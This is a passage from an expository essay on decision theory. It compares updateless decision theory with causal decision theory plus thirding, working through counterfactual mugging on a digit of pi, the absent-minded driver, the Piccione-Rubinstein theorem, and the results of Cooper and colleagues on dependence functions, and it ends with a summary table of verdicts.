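The argument also depends on what the AI knows when it writes the program. One commenter pointed out that if the supposed coin toss were whether 1 equals 1, no agent would have committed itself to paying, because it would have known the answer from the start. Nesov's view seems to have shifted. In 2009 he thought the case was essentially the same as the coin version and that one should probably pay. In a later comment he argued that an agent learns something about all the possible worlds it is comparing when it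 makes a mathematical discovery, but learns only where it is among them when it makes an ordinary observation. He did not know how an agent should balance its earlier and later assessments of a policy, but wrote that the answer here "seems to be" not to pay.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that an agent often does better by using what it can calculate. Its example has smaller stakes. The agent gains $2 if a bit is 1 and it would have paid on 0, and loses $1 if the bit is 0 and it pays. Before choosing a policy, it may look at a second bit, which matches the first 75 percent of the time. An agent who always pays expects to gain

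0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

An agent who looks, and pays only if the second bit is 1, expects to gain

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

Looking is therefore worth 12.5 cents, provided the second bit stays the same when Omega imagines the first one being 0. If Omega imagines the second bit as 0 too, it will predict a refusal and never pay. An agent that looks will then lose 12.5 cents on average, and would have done better to commit to paying without looking. The post concludes that an agent should use whatever information would be the same in Omega's imagined situation and ignore the rest. On this view, the agent pays to influence the predictor's computation and does not have to care about impossible worlds.

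This makes the updateless agent's reason for paying look more causal, but unlike a causal agent, it may still pay when it is sure it is not the computation Omega is running.

### Choosing what to ignore

Theorists who want an updateless agent to pay have to say which mathematical results it should ignore. It can hardly ignore all of them, because it needs mathematics to compare policies. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Scott Garrabrant explains why this is harder than ignoring observations. Simple models of updateless agents assume that the agent knows all of mathematics from the start. It can then choose a response to each possible observation in advance, and its later selves only have to follow those choices. An agent that learns mathematics over time has to hand control to a cleverer later self that it does not understand, and still ensure that this later self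 serves its original aims.

It is also unclear why the agent should care about the impossible branch. For the coin version, *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* stipulates that the agent values money equally in both worlds. In the pi version, one of the worlds contradicts arithmetic. According to *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, an agent can see that paying gets it nothing "in the real mathematical universe", and there is no satisfactory account of why it should pay anyway.

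*Notes on logical priors* proposes a technical solution in which the agent starts with two theories of arithmetic, one with the added axiom that the bit is 0 and the other with the axiom that it is 1. One of them must be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including every claim about what the agent would earn. The agent therefore draws valid proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length. It uses the relative frequency of proofs that running a certain program would lead to a certain payoff as the probability of that payoff. A proof that exploits the contradiction must first establish the true value of the bit, so it will usually be long. The agent then runs the program with the highest expected payoff across both theories. Because it chooses a program rather than an answer, it can pay Omega in the mugging and still calculate the bit when offered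 a straightforward bet on it.

In Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent chooses its policy early in its reasoning and uses its later conclusions only as that policy directs. The agent pays if the bit is too hard to calculate at that early stage. For it to pay on easier bits, it must choose even earlier, when it still takes "crazier possibilities" seriously. Demski calls the method a dirty trick because nothing in it determines which stage is right.

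In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski asks what happens if Omega comes back every week with the same bit. An updateless agent pays each time, since the original odds never change, and after two years it has handed over more than $10,000. As a compromise, Demski suggests that the agent may ignore a fact for some time but must eventually take it into account and stop paying. An imagined critic objects that an agent that expected this change of policy would have a reason to prevent it. Demski replies that an agent with very open-minded initial beliefs will give weight to many absurd possibilities. For example, it might give even odds to ending up in a world of lizards who reward it for refusing muggings on Earth. If it never dismissed such possibilities, they could keep determining what it does here.

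A causal agent with simulation uncertainty does not need this compromise. Suppose it cannot calculate the bit and thinks a simulation of it would have lived through the same weeks. At the hundredth request it is as unsure whether it is in a simulation as it was at the first, so it keeps paying. If it then learns how to calculate the bit, gets 0 and is certain of the result, it stops paying that week.

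## What the cases have in common: when the match can be proved

In the cases worked so far, the change in the policy's value equalled the causal gain from an act multiplied by the expected number of agents facing the choice. Newcomb's original problem has two agents, so a causal gain of $499,500 became a policy gain of $999,000. A theorem that predates the simulation argument, and comes from a problem about a forgetful driver, explains why the two calculations agree.

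### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagined a motorist who has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, but cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether she has already passed one. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, gives the outcomes simple values. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both to a motel is worth 1. The motorist can toss a biased coin at each exit. If she drives on with probability *b*, her policy is worth

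*b*(1 − *b*) × 4 + *b*² × 1 = 4*b* − 3*b*².

This is highest at *b* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

Now suppose she is at an exit and wonders whether to keep to this plan. She always comes to the first exit and comes to the second with probability *b*, so thirding gives her a credence of 1/(1 + *b*) in being at the first and *b*/(1 + *b*) in being at the second. At the first exit, driving on is worth 4 − 3*b* more than leaving. At the second, it is worth 3 less. The causal gain from driving on is therefore

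1/(1 + *b*) × (4 − 3*b*) − *b*/(1 + *b*) × 3 = (4 − 6*b*)/(1 + *b*).

The numerator is the slope of 4*b* − 3*b*², and the denominator is the expected number of exits she reaches. The slope and the gain are both zero only at *b* = 2/3, so the best coin to choose in advance is also the only one that CDT gives her no reason to change.

Her expected payoff does change when she reaches an exit. With *b* = 2/3, thirding raises it from 4/3 to 8/5, although she has learned only what she expected to learn. Schwarz regards this as a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those at the exit, but find no inconsistency. Their view seems right for the present purpose, because the higher figure comes from her 40 percent credence that she has already passed the disastrous exit, and it gives her no causal reason to toss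 a different coin.

### Why the gain follows the slope

Piccione and Rubinstein's general result covers problems in which all the agents are copies that follow the same policy and randomise independently. In these problems, every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable for CDT with thirding.

To see why, suppose first that all the agents observe the same thing. Take any policy and change it slightly. At each choice, the agent now has a small probability ε of performing a particular act *a*, and otherwise does what the policy recommends. The chance that two agents depart from the policy in the same run is of the order of ε², so for small ε only single departures matter. Let *N*(*s*) be the expected number of agents in position *s*, and let *G*(*s*) be what is gained if one agent there performs *a* while all the others follow the policy. The value of the policy then changes by about

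ε × the sum over all positions of *N*(*s*) × *G*(*s*).

If *N* is the expected number of agents in all positions together, thirding gives position *s* a credence of *N*(*s*)/*N*. The sum is therefore *N* times the gain that CDT assigns to *a*:

slope of the policy's value towards *a* = *N* × causal gain from *a*.

If a policy is the best, no small change can improve it, so no slope is positive and no act offers a causal gain. The acts the policy uses have an average gain of zero, so none of those gains can be negative either, and the policy is ratifiable. The argument requires *N* to be finite. It also requires thirding, because halfing does not weight positions by the expected number of agents in them.

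The driver who rescues 90 percent of payers and 10 percent of non-payers provides a check. In the model where he sometimes simulates the hitchhiker, somebody who pays with probability *p* gets a ride with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*, so the policy is worth

(0.1 + 0.8*p*) × (1,000,000 − 1,000*p*) dollars.

The slope of this is 799,900 − 1,600*p*. The expected number of agents who seem to be in town is 0.8 simulated ones plus 0.1 + 0.8*p* real ones, for a total of 0.9 + 0.8*p*. Dividing the slope by this total gives exactly the causal gain found earlier.

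Piccione and Rubinstein's setting also lets agents observe different things in different positions. The argument then applies to each observation separately, and thirding divides credence among the positions in which an agent would observe the same thing. The theorem on memoryless environments, mentioned under counterfactual mugging, restates this result for agents who act only on what they currently observe. It applies to counterfactual mugging and both versions of Newcomb's problem, as long as the predictor works by running a copy of the agent.

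### Ratifiable policies that are not the best

The converse of the theorem is false. According to Cooper and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2022 that a policy is ratifiable exactly when none of its slopes is positive. This condition holds at the highest point of a curve, but also at lower peaks and at the bottom of a valley.

Cooper and colleagues give an example with all of these. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. A drug makes Theodora face the choice twice without remembering the first time, and her silence counts only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins stay silent, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both testify, and 0 if only Theodora does. She expects Theodora to choose much as she does, but less decisively. If Dorothea stays silent with probability *p*, Theodora does so each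 time with probability

*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Dorothea can model this as Theodora running three simulations of her at each waking, then doing what the majority does five times in six and the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulated agents and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated. In advance, her policy is worth 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)².

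| Probability that Dorothea stays silent | Value in advance | Ratifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

Staying silent 36 percent of the time is the worst policy she could have, and CDT gives her no reason to change it. The policy is at least unstable, because silence becomes the better act if she thinks she is slightly more likely than that to stay silent, and testifying becomes better if she thinks she is slightly less likely. But requiring a policy to be stable under small changes in her estimate would not rule out always testifying, because near *p* = 0 a single simulated act is rarely decisive, so she has no reason to begin staying silent.

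To reach the best policy, the agent has to compare whole policies using the odds from before the toss, as an updateless agent does. If it instead compared the ratifiable policies by what it now expects to receive if all its copies act alike, it would choose always paying in the $101 offer where both simulated agents must pay, and that policy loses money on average. A CDT agent can then approve of the best policy at each choice, but selecting it requires the updateless standard.

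*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* calls a plan rationally choosable if one could rationally pick it from a list of whole plans, and rationally implementable if one could rationally follow it at each step. For exact copies, if we judge whole plans by their value in advance, the theorem guarantees that the best plan is implementable. It does not guarantee that an implementable plan is worth choosing, and the trap in transparent Newcomb with two displays is another case where one isn't.

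### Predictors modelled as samplers

Many predictors are not copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues use a *dependence function* to describe anything that responds to the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. The function maps each policy the agent might have to the policy the other thing will follow. The researchers look for functions that can be reproduced by drawing a fixed number of independent acts from the agent's policy and applying a rule to the results. If a function can be reproduced this way, the drawn acts can be treated as the acts of simulated agents, and Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem applies.

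It is possible exactly when the function can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts with no negative coefficients. The driver's record meets this condition, since his chance of offering a ride is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Theodora's cubic also meets it, once rewritten in terms of *p* and 1 − *p*.

A predictor who sees only sampled acts cannot fill the box with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*). To do so, it would have to always fill the box for an agent who tosses a fair coin and never fill it for an agent who is certain of either act. However many times it samples the coin-tosser, there is some chance that every sample will be the same act, and the coin-tosser will then look like an agent who is certain of that act.

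If the function is continuous but not a suitable polynomial, sampling can still approximate it. The predictor draws many acts and treats their observed frequencies as the agent's true probabilities. For example, if three of four sampled acts are cooperative, it responds as it would to an agent who cooperates 75 percent of the time. As the number of samples grows, the approximation converges uniformly to the original function. The best policies in the approximate problems are ratifiable, and they approach the best policies in the original problem.

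This result is weaker than it may appear. Cooper and colleagues show that an approximating function can stay very close to the original while having many small ripples, each of which may create new ratifiable policies. With suitably chosen ripples, a bad policy can also be a limit of ratifiable ones. The best policies differ only in that some sequence of ratifiable policies approaches them however the function is approximated.

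A second version of the twins' case shows how approximation affects the agent's beliefs. Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random one time in five, so she stays silent with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Theodora stays silent on both occasions with the same overall probability, so her probability on each occasion is the square root of that amount. Her dependence function is therefore not a polynomial. If each waking involves a large number *n* of simulations, the gain from staying silent is about 0.8/(2*n* + 1). Staying silent with certainty is then the only ratifiable policy, and it is also the best policy in advance. But Dorothea's credence that she is making her own choice, and not one of Theodora's, is only 1/(2*n* + 1). This is 0.05 percent with a thousand simulations at each waking, and it falls further as the model becomes more accurate.

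### Generalised Generalised Thirding

The proof considers only small changes to a policy, so a model of the predictor need not be right about large ones. Cooper and colleagues use this in two ways to extend their results to every differentiable dependence function, meaning one with a definite slope at each policy. One way lets the number of simulations depend on the policy the agent expects to follow. The other, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding, uses no simulations.

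For each thing that responds to the agent, it uses a weight ρ and a set of responses τ. When the agent's policy π moves a small step ε towards act *a*, the other thing's policy *F*(π) moves ρ times as fast towards τ(*a*):

*F*(π + ε(*a* − π)) ≈ *F*(π) + ερ(τ(*a*) − *F*(π)).

The agent then supposes that it might be that thing, and that if it is, choosing *a* will make it act according to τ(*a*). If *N*(*s*) is again the expected number of times that position *s* occurs, and ρ(*s*) is the weight of whatever acts there, the agent's credence in being at *s* is

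P(*s*) = ρ(*s*)*N*(*s*) / the sum over all positions *s′* of ρ(*s′*)*N*(*s′*).

With exact copies, one can set every weight to 1 and let every choice produce the chosen act, which gives ordinary thirding.

By Cooper and colleagues' Theorem 4, this method has the same guarantee as simulation. If the dependence functions are differentiable, a policy is ratifiable exactly when none of its slopes is positive, so every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable. The proof is the same as the earlier one, except that each position's expected number is multiplied by that position's weight.

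The driver who reads faces simulates nobody and is right nine times in ten. This driver always makes one forecast, and a hitchhiker who expects to pay gets to town with probability 0.9. If her weight as the real agent is fixed at 1, the weight of the forecast can take many values, three of which are shown in the table.

| Weight of the forecast | Credence in being the forecast | Chance of a ride if the forecast "refuses" | Gain from paying |
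|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 10% | $420,200 |
| 2 | 69% | 50% | $275,300 |
| 10 | 92% | 82% | $73,200 |

If the forecast is that the hitchhiker will pay, her chance of a ride is 90 percent in every row. A greater weight makes her more confident that she is the forecast but gives her less influence if she is. CDT recommends paying in every row.

When an agent has several possible observations, Cooper and colleagues apply the formula separately to each one. The weight for an observation measures the slope of the other thing's policy as the agent changes its behaviour only at that observation. If these slopes exist, the best policy is again ratifiable. The weights don't depend on what the agent would see if it were the other thing, so the method also covers twins in different situations.

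### Dependence that jumps

A predictor's response may also change abruptly. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of belief can then always make the best policy ratifiable, with a case where a predictor leaves an agent a bottle of wine. If the predictor foresees any chance that the agent will drink, it poisons the wine. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle 0, and drinking poison −100. An agent that drinks with probability *p* above zero gets −100*p* on average, so the best policy is never to drink.

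Suppose an agent expects to follow that policy. If the agent is the predictor's forecast, its choice makes no difference, because nobody is going to drink the wine. If it is the real agent, the wine is good, and drinking it gains 1. Any nonzero credence in being real therefore gives the agent a causal reason to drink, so never drinking is not ratifiable.

The proof requires a theory of belief to meet two conditions. First, the agent must have some credence in being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and must treat choosing an act as making that copy more likely to perform it. Second, the agent must have no credence in being in a position that cannot occur under its policy. Generalised Generalised Thirding meets both conditions where it applies, and both are hard to reject. Without the first, an agent could be certain that it was not the person holding the glass.

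A driver who rescues only people at least 50 percent likely to pay creates a similar jump. Someone below that level dies in the desert, and above it each extra percentage point costs an expected $10 in fares. The best policy is to pay with a probability of exactly one half, which is worth $999,500. The hitchhiker can be content with this policy in town only if she is indifferent between paying and refusing. If she has a credence of one half in being the driver's forecast, she is indifferent only if paying as the forecast raises the chance of rescue by almost exactly 0.1 percentage points, which offsets the $1,000 she loses by paying as the real hitchhiker.

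One could fit her beliefs to that figure. But if she came to value her life at $2,000,000, paying half the time would still be the best policy, while the same beliefs would give her a reason to always pay. Cooper and colleagues require that beliefs about who one is should not depend on what one wants, and no single set of beliefs works for more than one ratio of her life's value to the fare. They also show that a theory that always made the best policy ratifiable would have to treat the agent's choice as having no effect in some of these problems. Every policy that randomises would then be ratifiable too, so the match would not help the agent choose.

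Few real predictors respond this sharply. A driver who estimates the hitchhiker's probability of paying from 100 simulated trips, and drives if at least 50 end in payment, has a continuous dependence function. The best policy is then to pay about 70 percent of the time, which allows for bad luck in the sample, and by the theorem this policy is ratifiable. With 10,000 simulated trips the figure falls to about 52 percent, and the match fails only if the driver knows the exact probability.

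### Randomising separately

The requirement that agents randomise independently is easier to violate. Cooper and colleagues use an offer in which the agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulated agent does not take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the agent and its simulation randomise independently, the best policy is to choose a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average and which CDT also recommends.

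Now suppose the simulation reproduces the agent's coin toss as well as its mind. The real agent will always take the box the simulated agent took, which is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But this policy is not ratifiable, because an agent that expects to take neither box has a causal reason to take one. If the agent is real, each box has an even chance of containing $3 and costs $1, so taking one gains 50 cents on average. If it is the simulation, its choice has no effect on the payoff, because the real agent will not take a box.

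A predictor would create this situation by copying a program's random number generator along with the rest of its code. The agent would need a source of randomness that the predictor could not copy, such as a quantum measurement. Agents that cannot randomise at all face the related difficulty described for the $101 offer.

### Credences fitted to a policy

When the predictor runs simulations, one can argue for thirding without referring to policies. If two out of every three agents who make a given observation are simulated, two thirds is a reasonable credence in being simulated. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem is then informative, because it shows that a belief one could hold on other grounds leads CDT to accept the best policy.

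The weights in Generalised Generalised Thirding have no comparable support. They come from the slope of the driver's response, but the slope does not determine them. The hitchhiker's credence that she is the forecast rises towards 1 as the forecast's weight increases, and falls towards 0 as her own weight as the real agent increases. It can take any value strictly between 0 and 1, and CDT approves of paying at all of them.

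The number of simulations a predictor runs is a fact that its records might reveal, even though agents seldom know it. But nothing about a man who reads faces could show that the right weight was 1 rather than 10. Two hitchhikers with the same evidence could therefore hold credences of 53 and 92 percent, and nothing would settle who was closer to the truth, so it is hard to see what either of them would be uncertain about.

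Wanting to agree with one's earlier plan doesn't settle how to divide credence either. Schwarz wants the motorist's calculation at the exit to match the one she made before setting out, and concludes that she should be a halfer. His formula for EDT with halfing reduces to 4*b* − 3*b*², the value in advance. But if CDT uses his halfing credences and holds her coin at the other exit fixed, she would not keep any coin. She always prefers either to leave for certain or to drive on for certain, and then has a reason to change again. CDT needs thirding to agree with the same plan. Someone who chose her beliefs to agree with her plan would therefore have to decide between CDT and EDT before deciding how likely it was that she had passed the first exit.

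*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* separates the question of how to form beliefs from the question of what to maximise given those beliefs. For exact simulations, thirding determines the beliefs, CDT determines the choice, and the theorem shows how the two fit together. With fitted weights, the choice comes first and determines the beliefs, so the weights give a doubter no reason to accept the best policy in advance as the right standard.

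The table lists these conditions next to the verdicts. "Fitted weights" marks cases that a theorem covers only if the agent gives credence to being something it has evidence against being.

| Case | Condition met | CDT with thirding | Updateless verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, one simulation | Exact copies | One-box | One-box |
| Transparent Newcomb, simulation shown a full box | Exact copies | One-box | One-box |
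| Transparent Newcomb, one-boxing required on both displays | Exact copies, tested at each display | Always one-boxing and always two-boxing both ratifiable | One-box |
| Hitchhiker, driver simulates the trip | Exact copies | Pay | Pay |
| Hitchhiker, driver reads faces | Fitted weights only | Refuse; pay with fitted weights | Pay |
| Hitchhiker, driver with a 50 percent threshold | None: the response jumps | Paying half the time not ratifiable, except at one ratio of stakes | Pay with probability one half |
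| Counterfactual mugging, simulated agent told "tails" | Exact copies | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, honest Omega | Fitted weights only | Refuse; pay with fitted weights | Pay |
| $101 offer, both simulated payments required | Exact copies | Refusing, paying, and paying with probability 0.505 all ratifiable | Refuse |
| Bit of pi, agent certain it is 0 | Fitted weights only | Refuse | Pay if a calculation counts as evidence; otherwise refuse |
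| Twins in different shoes | Fitted weights only | Keep the $1,000; send the million with fitted weights | Send the million |
| Poisoned wine | None: the response jumps | Never drinking not ratifiable | Never drink |
| Two boxes at $1, shared randomness | None: no independent randomising | Taking neither not ratifiable | Take neither |
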